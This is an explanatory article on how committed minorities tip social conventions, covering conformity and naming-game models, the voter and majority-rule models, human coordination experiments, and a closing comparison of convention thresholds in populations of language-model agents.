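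The mean-field value is too high for many real networks. Bruggeman and colleagues ran their simulation on the e-mail contacts of 1,133 people at a university, and this network was close to tipping at a turmoil level of T = 0.101. The network is more than twice as large as the largest of the dense random networks, yet it needed about half as much turmoil. Its members see only a small part of it, and their contacts often know one another, so a few accidents can tip a neighbourhood without affecting the entire university.

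By the same equations, the critical mass, the share of people cooperating at Tc, is about 12 percent. From there cooperation jumps to more than 99 percent. The formula that Bruggeman and colleagues print for the critical mass gives about 45 percent, but it has a minus sign where their preceding equations require a plus. Correcting the sign also reverses one of their conclusions: the share of defectors at the tipping point rises, rather than falls, as interest in the good increases. A group with more interest in the good therefore tips when fewer people are cooperating.

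### What a stronger interest does

Suppose everyone's interest in the good doubles from S0 = 0.25 to S0 = 0.5, while Δ stays at 0.75. A cooperating neighbour then counts 1.25, and a defecting one counts −0.25, which is half its previous weight. People therefore join without an accident once a sixth of their neighbours cooperate, instead of a third. Critical turmoil falls from 0.241 to about 0.090, and the critical mass falls from 12 percent to about 4 percent.

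The result holds only while Δ stays the same, as Bruggeman and colleagues state. Raising C from 1 to 1.5 and leaving D at 1/2 also doubles S0, but Δ then rises to 1, and Tc goes up slightly, to about 0.28. This happens because the distance between the two behaviours in this model also sets how strongly people conform, and stronger conformists make fewer mistakes. Increasing the value of cooperating therefore doesn't lower critical turmoil unless defection also becomes less attractive.

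So far the whole crowd has become keener. When only the initiative takers have a higher S0, their influence works in an unexpected way.

Suppose one member of the pair, Ana, now has an interest of 0.5, while the other, Ben, keeps the usual 0.25. Both are defecting. H rises by 1.5 if Ana cooperates first, as in the ordinary pair, but by only 0.75 if Ben does. At T = 0.25, Ben is about twenty times as likely as Ana to make the first move, even though Ana has the higher interest.

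The reason is that a switch always changes a person's S by the same amount, 2Δ, whatever that person's S0. How much the switch raises or lowers H depends only on the neighbours. Ana's interest makes no difference to what Ana does. It makes her defection less discouraging to Ben and would make her cooperation more encouraging. (If both had a high interest, each would encourage the other, and both would move sooner.)

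This differs from the usual idea of an initiative taker, and from the high-stakes household in the energy cooperative, which joined at three members because joining was worth more to it. It also conflicts with an explanation Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak offer for the effect, that leaders start cooperating at lower turmoil and so reduce Tc for the group. By the published formula, this holds for keen people surrounded by other keen people, but not for one keen person among ordinary ones.

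The formula could still make sense if Ben can tell that Ana is eager to go, and so feels less bound by her standing still. But then people would be responding to how much their neighbours care as well as to what they do, and they wouldn't learn the former from visible behaviour alone.

### A few keen members or a few committed ones

In a large mixed crowd, the keen members affect the result only by raising the average interest. Everyone faces the same M and is equally likely to cooperate, so the mean-field equation is unchanged except that the population's average interest replaces S0. If 10 percent have an interest of 0.5 and the rest 0.25, the average is 0.275, and critical turmoil is about 0.222 instead of 0.241.

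Committed members need a different equation. In the supplement to the street-fight paper, Mak works out the case of people who never fight. Reversing the sign gives people who always cooperate. If they make up a share q of the crowd, and the others are ordinary conformists,

M = S0 + qΔ + (1 − q)Δ tanh(ΔM/T)

The table compares the two kinds of initiative taker. Its figures are new calculations from the published equations, with S0 = 0.25 for ordinary members and Δ = 0.75 for everyone. Bruggeman and his coauthors do not report these figures.

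| Share of initiative takers | Tc if they have doubled interest | Tc if they always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 0.232 | 0.193 |
| 10% | 0.222 | 0.149 |
| 20% | 0.205 | 0.072 |
| 30% | 0.188 | 0.013 |
| One third | 0.183 | 0 |

If 10 percent of the crowd is committed, critical turmoil falls about five times as much as if 10 percent is keen. A keen member adds 0.25 to the sum of behaviours, whether cooperating or not. A committed member usually adds 1.5, by contributing 1 where an ordinary member would have contributed −1/2. About 55 percent of the crowd, a majority, would need a doubled interest to match the effect of 10 percent who always cooperate.

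Making the keen members keener does not close the gap. The strongest interest the model allows at this Δ is 0.75, because defecting then counts as zero. Even if 10 percent had that level of interest, Tc would fall only to about 0.205.

Keen and committed members differ most when there is no turmoil. Keen members then have no effect, because they conform like everyone else and nobody deviates by accident. Committed members can still tip the crowd, but only if there are enough of them to win over a conformist who sees no other cooperators. This requires a share of D/(C + D), or one third. With a smaller share, the others never change.

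Turmoil and commitment can therefore replace each other. A crowd with 20 percent committed members needs less than a third as much turmoil to tip as it would without them. More people can be cooperating at the tipping point even though Tc is lower. With 10 percent committed, about 17 percent of the crowd is cooperating when it tips, compared with 12 percent when no one is committed. Committed members account for 10 of those 17 percentage points, so fewer people have to join by mistake.

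The figure of one third depends on the values chosen for C and D and is not an empirical estimate. Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak set C to 1 by convention and D halfway between 0, where there is no dilemma, and 1, where there is no reason to cooperate. With C = 1.25 and D = 0.25, the required share would be one sixth. The comparison between the two kinds of member carries over to other values.

The calculation also spreads the committed members evenly, so everyone sees the same share of them. In a real network, some people would see several and others none, so a few committed members might have more or less effect than the table indicates, depending on where they are.

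### How good the evidence is for a few initiative takers

Bruggeman and Sprik claim that a few initiative takers reduce Tc for the majority. However, their simulation gives the higher interest to all ten members of one subgroup and the ordinary interest to all ten members of another. They write that the result extends to small numbers of initiative takers among many others, but mark this "not shown", so readers cannot see how many initiative takers there were, how keen they were, or how far Tc fell.

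Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak later repeat the claim. In the mean-field equations, the effect of a single person depends on the size of the group. In a group of ten, one person with doubled interest raises the average interest by a tenth and lowers Tc by about 8 percent. In a crowd of a hundred, the same person lowers Tc from 0.241 to 0.239, a difference that random variation between simulation runs could easily hide. A mean-field calculation is a rough guide to a group of ten, but if everyone responds to the average, the effect of one person must shrink as the crowd grows.

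One person who always cooperates would make more of a difference, particularly in a very small group. In a group of three who all watch one another, a single committed member is half of what each of the others sees. That is above the threshold of one third, so both join even without accidents. In a group of four, the committed member is exactly a third of what each of the others sees, which puts them right at the threshold between joining and waiting. In a group of five or more, one committed member is not enough without accidents.

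The street fights could in principle have tested the effect of initiative takers, but the videos did not provide enough information. Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak noticed people who started fighting on their own, but could not tell leaders from other initiative takers and had no measure of anybody's interest in the fight. A burst of violence occurred in four groups for which their model predicted none. They suggest that some of the fighters may have had a higher S0 than average. This explanation fits the theory, but any other unmeasured difference that made those groups quicker to fight could also explain the violence.

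## How large must a committed minority be to overturn a convention in theory?

In the conformity model of Bruggeman and colleagues, a crowd without turmoil does not shift until about a third of its members are committed. The best-known theoretical figure is much lower, at about a tenth. It comes from a model of conventions, which are habits that people keep up because others do, such as a greeting or a word for something. The figure is lower partly because people in this model can know both the old and new conventions for a while before they settle on one.

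### Two words for the same room

Suppose everyone on a large housing estate calls the shared basement "the cellar", and a few residents start calling it "the workshop". Physicists model this kind of contest as a naming game. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) studied a version with two words, in which each resident knows one or both.

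At each step, the computer picks a random speaker, then a random listener from the speaker's contacts. The speaker says a word they know, choosing at random if they know both. If the listener doesn't know the word, they learn it. If the listener already knows it, the two agree on it and both forget the other word.

A resident who knows only "cellar" therefore needs at least two conversations to switch. In the first, they learn "workshop" and enter the mixed state of knowing both words. They then drop "cellar" if they hear "workshop" again or say "workshop" to someone who knows it. But if they hear "cellar" first, they go back to knowing only "cellar".

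Committed residents know only the new word and never learn the old one. They speak no more often than anyone else, and each of their remarks has no more effect than anyone else's.

### Where the old word loses its hold

Xie and colleagues begin with a mean-field calculation in which everyone can talk to everyone. A share p of the population is committed to the new word, A. Among the others, n_A is the share who know only the new word, n_B the share who know only the old word, and n_AB the share who know both. These shares change at the rates

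dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_A n_AB + (3/2) p n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_B n_AB − p n_B

The first three terms treat the two words alike. People who know different words teach each other, two people in the mixed state settle on one word together, and people in the mixed state tend to join whichever side they meet more often. Only the last terms favour the new word. Committed speakers move old-word users into the mixed state at the rate p n_B, and their conversations with people in the mixed state produce new-word users at the rate (3/2) p n_AB. (The factor is 3/2 because agreement follows every time the committed person speaks, and half the time when the other person does.)

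The old word survives if these equations have a steady state in which some people still know nothing else. Writing z for the square root of n_B, Xie and colleagues show that any such state must satisfy

z³ − (2 − p/2)z + 1 + p/2 = 0

With no committed residents, this equation has two usable solutions. At z = 1, everybody uses the old word. At z = 0.618, about 38 percent know only the old word, 38 percent know only the new one and 24 percent know both. The second state is unstable because a slight lead for either word grows until everyone uses it. As p increases, the two solutions move towards each other until they meet at p = 0.0979 and disappear, much as the defecting state does at critical turmoil. For any larger p, the population can settle only when everyone uses the new word.

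The table shows where a population that starts with the old word settles, calculated from these equations.

| Committed | Only the old word | Both words | Only the new word, uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 88.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 9% | 74.1% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 9.79% | 65.0% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Up to the tipping point, the minority appears to make modest progress. When the committed share is just below the critical 10 percent, nearly two-thirds of the population still know only the old word, but a slightly larger minority converts all of them. The 10 percent includes only committed members, while about 35 percent of the population know the new word at the tipping point.

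A smaller committed group can also win if it starts with enough ordinary supporters. With 5 percent committed, the unstable state has another 28 percent who know only the new word and 22 percent who know both. If the new word starts with somewhat more support than that, the rest of the population will adopt it.

Xie and colleagues mention the American civil-rights movement as a historical precedent, since it began shortly after African Americans passed 10 percent of the population. This is weak support for the model, because the 10 percent includes all African Americans, not only those who campaigned for the cause without ever wavering. The committed share must have been far smaller.

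The threshold also depends on how much commitment varies between people and how divided the majority is. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports naming-game thresholds from 10 to 40 percent when some people are more committed than others. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) extends the game to many competing opinions and finds that a smaller committed minority can win over the uncommitted when they are divided among more opinions.

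### A wait that may never end

In a finite population, the committed minority always wins eventually, even if it is below the critical share. The old word can't win outright because the committed members never adopt it, and one long run of luck for the new word is enough to eliminate it. Xie and colleagues measure how long this takes in rounds, each with as many conversations as there are people.

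Below the critical share, the expected wait for the convention to be overturned grows exponentially with population size, N. The population stays near the steady state in the table until, by chance, enough conversations favor the new word to push it past the unstable state. In a larger population, more conversations have to favor the new word before others undo their effect. If 1,000 people would need about 1,000 rounds, 2,000 people would need about a million, because doubling N squares the exponential factor. Xie and colleagues estimate that as the committed share, p, approaches the critical share, p_c, the exponent shrinks roughly as (p_c − p)^1.65, so each additional committed person shortens the wait considerably.

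Above the critical share, the time needed to overturn the convention grows only with the logarithm of the population size N, so a million people need about twice as many rounds as a thousand. In the simulations, adding more committed members beyond that share made little difference to the speed.

The tipping point is therefore sharp in a city but blurred in a small group. A minority of 8 percent might overturn a convention by chance within a reasonable time in an apartment building, but in a population of millions this could take longer than any society lasts.

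### People with few contacts

Few people talk to everyone, so Xie and colleagues also simulated random networks, in which ties join pairs of people at random, and scale-free networks, which have a few hubs. With committed members placed at random, both kinds of network had a tipping point like that of the fully connected population.

On random networks where people had few contacts, a slightly smaller committed minority could overturn the convention than in a population where everyone could talk to everyone. But a minority large enough to win took longer to do so.

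Zhang, Lim and Szymanski (2013), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, calculated the size of the first effect. They replaced the mean-field equations with equations that track each kind of tie, such as ties between an old-word user and someone who knows both words. The critical share falls from 10 percent in the fully connected population to about 8 percent when people have ten contacts on average, and to 5 percent when they have four.

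When people have few contacts, they mostly talk to those who already share their word. The population divides into blocks that each use one word, and people who know both live mainly on the borders. A resident who has just learned "workshop" from a committed neighbour is likely to hear it again from that neighbour, because the resident talks to only four people. In the fully connected population, the resident would almost certainly hear "cellar" next.

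### Why indecision helps a minority

*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2022) changes two rules of the game. People who could agree on a word do so only with probability β, and otherwise everyone keeps the words they know. Conversations can also involve more than two people. With β = 1 and only pairs talking, this is the game that Xie and colleagues studied.

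The critical mass can be very small when β is low. An earlier version of the paper, *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021), reports that committed groups of less than 3 percent overturned the convention on different kinds of networks, and that 0.3 percent (one person in a population of 327) was sometimes enough.

This seems paradoxical because the paper describes people with a low β as more resistant to social influence, so one would expect them to be harder for a minority to convert. But a low β only makes people slower to discard one of two words they already know. They still learn a new word the first time they hear it.

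Early on, this protects the minority. Someone who has just learned "workshop" while nearly everyone else says "cellar" listens once and speaks once in an average round. When they listen, they hear "cellar" and forget "workshop" with probability β. When they speak, they say "cellar" half the time, again forgetting "workshop" with probability β, and say "workshop" the other half, which teaches it to someone else. They therefore lose the word at a rate of 1.5β per round and pass it on at a rate of 0.5, so on average they teach it to 1/(3β) people before forgetting it.

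That number works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. At β = 1, each learner passes the word to a third of a person on average, so one remark by a committed resident reaches 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5 people. At β = 0.4, each learner passes it to 0.83 people on average, so the same remark reaches six, even though the committed residents speak no more than they did at β = 1.

Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues introduced β in *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics*, along with equations for a population without committed members. The next table gives new calculations that add committed members to those equations, for a fully connected population whose members talk in pairs.

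| β | People who learn the new word from one committed remark, early on | Critical committed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 8.3% |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2.1% |
| 0.35 | 21 | 0.6% |

The critical share drops below 3 percent at a β of about 0.44 and reaches zero at β = 1/3, where each learner passes the word to one other person on average. Baronchelli and colleagues had already found that agreement on a single word becomes unstable below this value, even without committed members. The tiny minorities in this model therefore overturn a majority agreement that is already close to collapsing without them.

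Baronchelli and colleagues call a low β an "irresolute attitude". That term describes people with a low β better than "resistance" does, because they are undecided between the two words rather than loyal to the old one.

When β is below one third, indecision still helps a committed minority make its word the more common one, but it also makes the old word harder to eliminate. Suppose β is 0.3 and 1 percent of the population is committed. By the same equations, the old word soon loses its dominance, and about 18 percent of people end up knowing only the old word, 35 percent only the new one (including the committed) and 47 percent both. But the old word never dies out, because people who know both keep teaching it to others. It disappears only if the committed share exceeds 1 − 3β, which is 10 percent at β = 0.3 and 40 percent at β = 0.2.

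In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) found the same turning point in a variant where only the listener forgets a word. They write s for the probability that a listener who knows both words keeps both. In their formula, the critical share is 7.2 percent when s is zero and falls to zero as s approaches one half. When s is above one half, full conversion requires a committed share of more than 2s − 1, which is 20 percent at s = 0.6.

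Real loyalty to the old convention has the opposite effect. *Social consensus and tipping points with opinion inertia* (Doyle, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2014) models people who hold one opinion at a time and switch only after hearing the other several times in a row. Nobody is permanently committed, but the minority can be harder to convert than the majority. When both sides must hear the other opinion twice in a row, the new opinion wins only if it starts with a majority. If its holders need more repetitions than their opponents to switch, it can win from a minority.

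When these numbers are large, the share needed at the start is roughly proportional to the majority's number divided by the square root of the minority's. Doubling the majority's inertia therefore doubles the share that the minority needs, unless the minority also becomes four times as stubborn.

In the game of Iacopini and colleagues, where one speaker addresses a whole group, a committed minority's prospects do not steadily improve or worsen as groups get larger. A single remark can teach the new word to several people at once, but whether the group can then settle on it depends on the rule for agreement. Under a strict rule, every listener must already know the word. One committed member is therefore enough to block the old word, but one listener who has never heard the new word also blocks that. Under a looser rule, only one listener needs to know the word.

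The size of the critical mass thus depends heavily on β, which describes people's habits of mind and is hard to observe. A campaigner who expects 2 percent to be enough is assuming that people who could agree on a word fail to do so more than half the time.

### Copying one person or following a majority

Other models of opinion put the critical share anywhere from zero to well above 10 percent. In the voter model, each person now and then picks a random neighbour and adopts that neighbour's opinion. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, added zealots to this model. They were mainly interested in zealots on opposing sides, but their mean-field equation also covers a population with zealots on one side only. If these make up a share z and everybody else starts with the old opinion, the share of the population that still holds it after t rounds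 is

(1 − z)e^(−zt)

The share of the others who have not changed their minds shrinks to zero over time with any proportion of zealots above zero, though more slowly when there are fewer zealots. Half of the others have changed their minds after about 7 rounds with 10 percent zealots, and after about 69 rounds with 1 percent.

The voter model has no threshold because only the zealots pull consistently in one direction. When two uncommitted people disagree, either is equally likely to copy the other, so their influence cancels out on average. In the naming game, the majority pulls people back towards the old word, since someone who has just learned the new word will probably hear the old one next.

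Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* showed that in the voter model, a single zealot brings an infinite population on a line or a flat grid to unanimity, though extremely slowly on the grid. In three or more dimensions, the zealot's influence fades with distance, according to *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012). Mobilia's zealot is biased towards one opinion but not fully committed to it. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that this was the original meaning of "zealot" in work on the voter model.

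Majority rule produces a threshold again. Galam and Jacobs (2007), in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, divide the population at random into groups of three. Within each group, everyone adopts the majority opinion except the "inflexibles", who always keep theirs. Then the groups break up and new ones form. If a is the share of inflexibles and P the share of the population currently on their side, the share after the next round is

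P³ + 3P²(1 − P) + a(1 − P)²

The first two terms count the people in groups where the inflexibles' side has a majority. The third counts inflexibles who keep their opinion when grouped with two opponents.

With 10 percent inflexibles and everyone else initially opposed, support rises to 11.5 percent and stops. In a group of three, it takes two supporters to convert the third member, and any given person is grouped with two inflexibles only 1 percent of the time. Most converts also switch back in the next round, when they land in a group with two opponents.

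When the share of inflexibles, a, exceeds 3 − 2√2, or about 17 percent, the state in which the majority holds out disappears. The inflexibles then win from any starting point, though it may take many rounds. Galam and Jacobs calculate that with 20 percent inflexibles and no other supporters, support reaches only 38 percent after ten rounds. It takes 15 rounds to reach a majority, and then only about six more to win over practically everyone.

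All these calculations assume that the majority has no committed members of its own, and their results depend on how people are assumed to respond to others' opinions. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) argues that this response determines whether a committed minority can overturn a convention. If people copy one person at a time, a committed minority of any size can succeed. If they can hold two conventions at once, the minority needs about a tenth of the population or less, and if they follow the majority in groups of three, it needs about a sixth. There is no reason to expect a single critical share for all conventions, whether a tenth or the quarter often quoted from laboratory work.

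### Changing a word costs nothing

Nobody in the naming game gains or loses anything. A resident who says "workshop" to a listener who knows only "cellar" teaches the listener a word and can carry on as before. Xie and colleagues chose the game for situations in which changing one's mind has little downside, or in which people change without deliberating. They think models in which adopters stay with their choice are better suited to innovations that require an investment. They also suggest extending their model to people who switch only when it benefits them.

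People give something up when they contribute to a public good. A neighbour who compares the sums will stay out of the energy cooperative's discount scheme unless enough others are joining, however often a committed household argues for it. A committed tenth of the residents can change what people call the basement, but may not be able to get them to pay for the panels on the roof.

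## What happened when committed minorities were planted in real groups?

In the naming game, a committed tenth of the group can win over the rest, who lose nothing by changing their word. Economists who study conventions expect more resistance, because people who break with the majority usually lose something by it. *Creating Critical Mass*, a summary from sociologist Damon Centola's laboratory, the Network Dynamics Group, cites this conflict between theories as the reason for an experiment with human participants and real money.

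### A name for a face

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. Each group had 20 to 30 members, including confederates who worked for the experimenters.

All members of a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round, the computer paired them at random, and both partners typed a name for the face at the same time. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw the name their partner had typed, but not who the partner was. They didn't know how many others were playing and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed, but every group still settled on a single name.

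Then the confederates all began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and stuck to it until the end. The other players could not tell who the confederates were. The experimenters chose names that had often won in earlier experiments, so that the new name would not be at a disadvantage.

The groups were matched in five pairs. Both groups in a pair were the same size, but one had a committed minority of at most 21 percent and the other had one of at least 25 percent. In the five groups with the smaller minorities, players who tried the new name tended to drop it, and on average only 6 percent of the ordinary players were using it in the final round. Minorities of 25 to 27 percent won over between 72 and 100 percent of the ordinary players, and a minority of 31 percent won over all of them. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the one that failed.

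For this task, a committed minority of 10 percent is not enough to tip the group, at least within the 45 rounds that a game lasted on average. It is unclear where between 21 and 25 percent the tipping point lies, because no group had a minority in that range. In a group of 20, four confederates make up 20 percent and five make up 25, so experiments with groups of this size cannot locate it much more precisely.

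### Why memory matters

Before the experiment, Centola and colleagues had predicted a tipping point of about a quarter. Their model keeps the naming game's speakers and listeners, but ordinary speakers use the name they heard most often in their last M conversations as a listener. This is the best response if the next partner is like the recent ones. Data from earlier experiments on the same website suggested that M is about 12, and with this value the model correctly predicts about 80 percent of the players' choices.

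A short calculation shows where the quarter comes from. Suppose a share c of a large population is committed, and a share b of all speakers uses the new name. Let f(b) be the chance that an ordinary person uses it too. This is the chance of having heard it in at least seven of the last twelve conversations, plus half the chance of a six–six split. The population comes to rest when

b = c + (1 − c) f(b)

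With 21 percent committed, about 1.5 percent of the others happen to hear the new name often enough to adopt it. Their use of the name makes it slightly more common, but adoption stops at about 2 percent. With 25 percent committed, 3.4 percent adopt it at first, then 5.4 percent, then 6.8 percent, and the share keeps growing. The threshold is 24.2 percent, the same as Centola and colleagues found in simulations of 1,000 to 100,000 people.

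The next table repeats the calculation for other memory lengths.

| Conversations remembered | Ordinary people who adopt the new name at first, with 25% committed | Critical committed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 11% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 22% |
| 12 | 3.4% | 24% |
| 13 | 2.4% | 26% |
| 100 | practically none | 39% |

With a memory of one, people repeat the last name they heard, as in the voter model, so any number of zealots eventually wins. With a longer memory, a few encounters in a row with the minority no longer change anyone's mind. The simulations by Centola and colleagues give nearly the same values, with a critical share of 40 percent for a memory of 100. Memories of 9 to 13 conversations fit the players' choices well, so the model predicts a critical share in the range of 22 to 26 percent for the experiment.

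The predicted tipping point hardly depends on group size, but chance makes it less sharp in groups of fewer than 1,000, as in the naming game. Short games make it even less sharp, so in fewer than 100 rounds, the tipping point of a group of 24 could appear anywhere between 20 and 30 percent. Limiting each person to ten contacts lowers the tipping point slightly, but it stays above 20 percent.

### A convention nobody cared about

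The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and the convention that the confederates tried to overturn was only a few dozen rounds old. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, compares such cases to Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, which took ten minutes. Drivers want only to be on the same side as everyone else, and this preference is equally strong in all of them and doesn't change over time. Few conventions other than driving and language are so simple.

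Centola and colleagues say that 25 percent is not a universal value and that emotional attachment to a convention can make it harder to change. They add that a preference for the established convention would raise the critical share only marginally, but this is true only if the preference is mild. If players like the old name just enough to choose it whenever their memory is evenly split, the calculation above gives a critical share of 29 percent instead of 24. If matching on the old name pays twice as much as matching on the new one, the critical share rises to about 43 percent.

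### When the first to change lose money

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members have different preferences and are penalized for moving first. They divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", most of them with 20 members. In every period, the computer paired members at random, and each member chose blue or green.

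At first everybody earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. But in each period, anyone who still earned more from blue had a 10 percent chance that their payoffs would change permanently in favour of green. Before long, nearly everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched to green. The obstacle was a penalty for partners who chose different colours. It grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first people to choose green faced the largest penalty.

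In the model that Andreoni and colleagues tested, someone who prefers green switches to it once the share of others choosing green reaches

0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

Here b is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour, p is the maximum penalty, and γ is the number of periods by which people think their own switch will bring the change forward. People who expect to make no difference have a γ of zero. The share calculated with that value is the society's tipping point, because once that share of people choose green, even those who expect to make no difference have reason to switch. It includes everyone choosing green, whereas the share in Centola's experiment included only committed members.

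If b is 14 percent of p, the tipping point is 43 percent, and a person will go first only if they believe that doing so will speed up the change by at least six periods. If b is 40 percent of p, the tipping point is 30 percent, and they need only believe that it will speed up the change by one and a half periods. With the spread of beliefs that Andreoni and colleagues estimate from their data, about 1 percent of those who prefer green would go first at the higher tipping point and about 55 percent at the lower one.

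Six societies played under each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Tipping point (share choosing green) | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of twenty | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
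| Reward for the earliest adopters | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies under the first four conditions. It also predicts that the chance of change drops suddenly when the tipping point rises above 35 percent. That figure is the highest tipping point that a society can be expected to reach without help, not the size of the minority that a norm change requires. The experiment can't confirm the exact figure because it tested no tipping points between 30 percent and about 40 percent.

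In the baseline societies, the share choosing green never rose above 20 percent, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers. Letting players set the penalty did not help green spread. Those who still preferred blue chose high penalties, and then many who preferred green did the same to avoid the losses of a transition.

An opinion poll, by contrast, changed no payoffs but brought about change in five of six societies. It showed people who were waiting for one another that most of them wanted the same thing. Instant information about others' choices had nearly the opposite effect. Potential starters saw how many people were still choosing blue, and fewer of them tried to start a change.

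Rewarding the four earliest adopters of the winning colour produced a group of starters in all six societies, but only three societies changed. People slightly more cautious than the starters got no reward, and a society cannot reach its tipping point without them. A gap in the thresholds can stop the crowd in Granovetter's model in the same way.

Efferson doubts that every society has a tipping point. When two groups define themselves by opposite behaviours, such as wearing or refusing face masks during a pandemic, rising adoption in one group may lead the other to value its refusal more.

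### Habit and the pull of a trend

Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, looked more closely at how individuals switch. They ran 20 groups of 12 players, with 148 human participants. Two, three or four players in each group (17, 25 or 33 percent) were committed computer programs. Other programs, which copied the majority, replaced people who had dropped out.

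The players acted as company directors choosing between two products, Eta and Tao, and after each round they saw how the whole group had voted. Once all the humans agreed on one product, the committed programs voted for the other in every round. The humans shared a bonus only if all 12 players voted for the same product within 24 rounds. The bonus started at £12 and shrank by 25 pence a round, and humans who had voted more often for the winning product received larger shares.

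The minority's product won in 16 of the 20 groups. This success rate is weak evidence of how large a critical mass must be, because the groups had to agree unanimously, which gave the minority a veto. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, only the minority's product could win once the programs had stopped yielding. A single program could have forced the same choice on a group that understood this.

The round-by-round votes are more informative. Ye and colleagues found evidence of inertia, as people were 36 percentage points more likely to vote for a product if they had voted for it in the previous round. They also found evidence of trend-seeking, as people were 31 points more likely to choose a product if everyone else had just switched to it. Both estimates account for how many others were already voting for the product. But the bonus may have encouraged both habits, since it rewarded consistency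 as well as quick agreement.

People also differed in how strongly they showed these habits. Ye and colleagues classified 85 participants as explorers, who were willing to try the minority's product early, and 53 as non-explorers, who mostly waited for a majority. They built a model in which both types like to match others, but explorers respond more to trends and non-explorers more to habit. In this model, if a quarter of a large population uses the new option and nothing has changed since the last round, an explorer has a 6.6 percent chance of trying it and a non-explorer has a 0.7 percent chance.

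In simulated populations of 1,000, committed minorities of more than 25 percent always set off a change, usually in fewer than 150 rounds. Minorities below 19 percent failed to do so within 50,000 rounds, however many explorers there were. Between these values, the outcome depended on the number of explorers, and a small drop in that number could lengthen the delay before a change from tens of rounds to more than 50,000.

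Once a change began, it was quick even after a long delay, because people in the model respond to trends as well as to how many others make each choice. Committed members who keep repeating the same choice don't create a trend, but explorers who join them do. A campaign can therefore seem to be failing for a long time and then win within a few rounds.

### Scripted confederates and real zealots

The minorities planted by Centola's and Ye's teams had advantages over real ones. They existed from the start, agreed on one alternative and never gave up. Real zealots have to find one another first, and they may disagree about what should replace the old convention.

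Committed members also have to bear a cost until others start to switch. In Centola's game, when a quarter of the group uses a new name and everyone else keeps to the old one, a player using the old name gains about 5 cents a round, and one using the new name loses about 5. Sticking with the new name therefore costs about 10 cents a round. The confederates had instructions to accept this loss, but real players would have needed a reason to do so.

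Andreoni and colleagues partly answer this objection, because the people who started change in their experiment were not following a script. Early movers tended to be more willing to take risks and less inclined to conform, and men and women were equally likely to move early. Most early movers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in societies that did change. So some people will accept a loss to start a change, but the baseline societies never had enough of them.

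In other ways, the confederates were weaker than real zealots. They could only type a name, whereas an activist can give reasons, organise friends and draw on a good reputation. But a reputation can also hurt, because a group that recognises its zealots may ignore or shun them. Neither the players in Centola's game nor the directors in Ye's could do that.

Scripted confederates are a realistic model of some minorities. Centola and colleagues mention that the Chinese government uses people who post anonymously on social media to change the tone of discussion. These people already have their instructions, and readers can't easily tell who they are. For a movement of volunteers, the experiments estimate how large a committed group must be to tip the majority once it has formed, but not how likely it is to form.

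### Populations of language-model agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming experiment with AI agents. Each agent was a copy of a large language model, a program that generates text. In every round, randomly paired agents each chose one of two letters, Q or M. They gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent received a record of its own last few rounds but no information about the rest of the population.

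When the agents started without a convention, most populations settled on M more often than on Q, although individual agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often. Ashery and colleagues call the letter that wins more often the strong convention and the other the weak one. They then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned the convention.

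| Language model | Agents | Committed agents needed against the strong convention | Committed agents needed against the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Only the Claude agents came close to the human result, and only for them did the direction make no difference. The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents. The Llama 2 agents gave up the strong convention only when two-thirds of the population was committed to the other letter, which is a majority. The numbers come from ten runs per setting, or three for Llama 3. All four models are much less capable than the best current ones, whose thresholds may be quite different.

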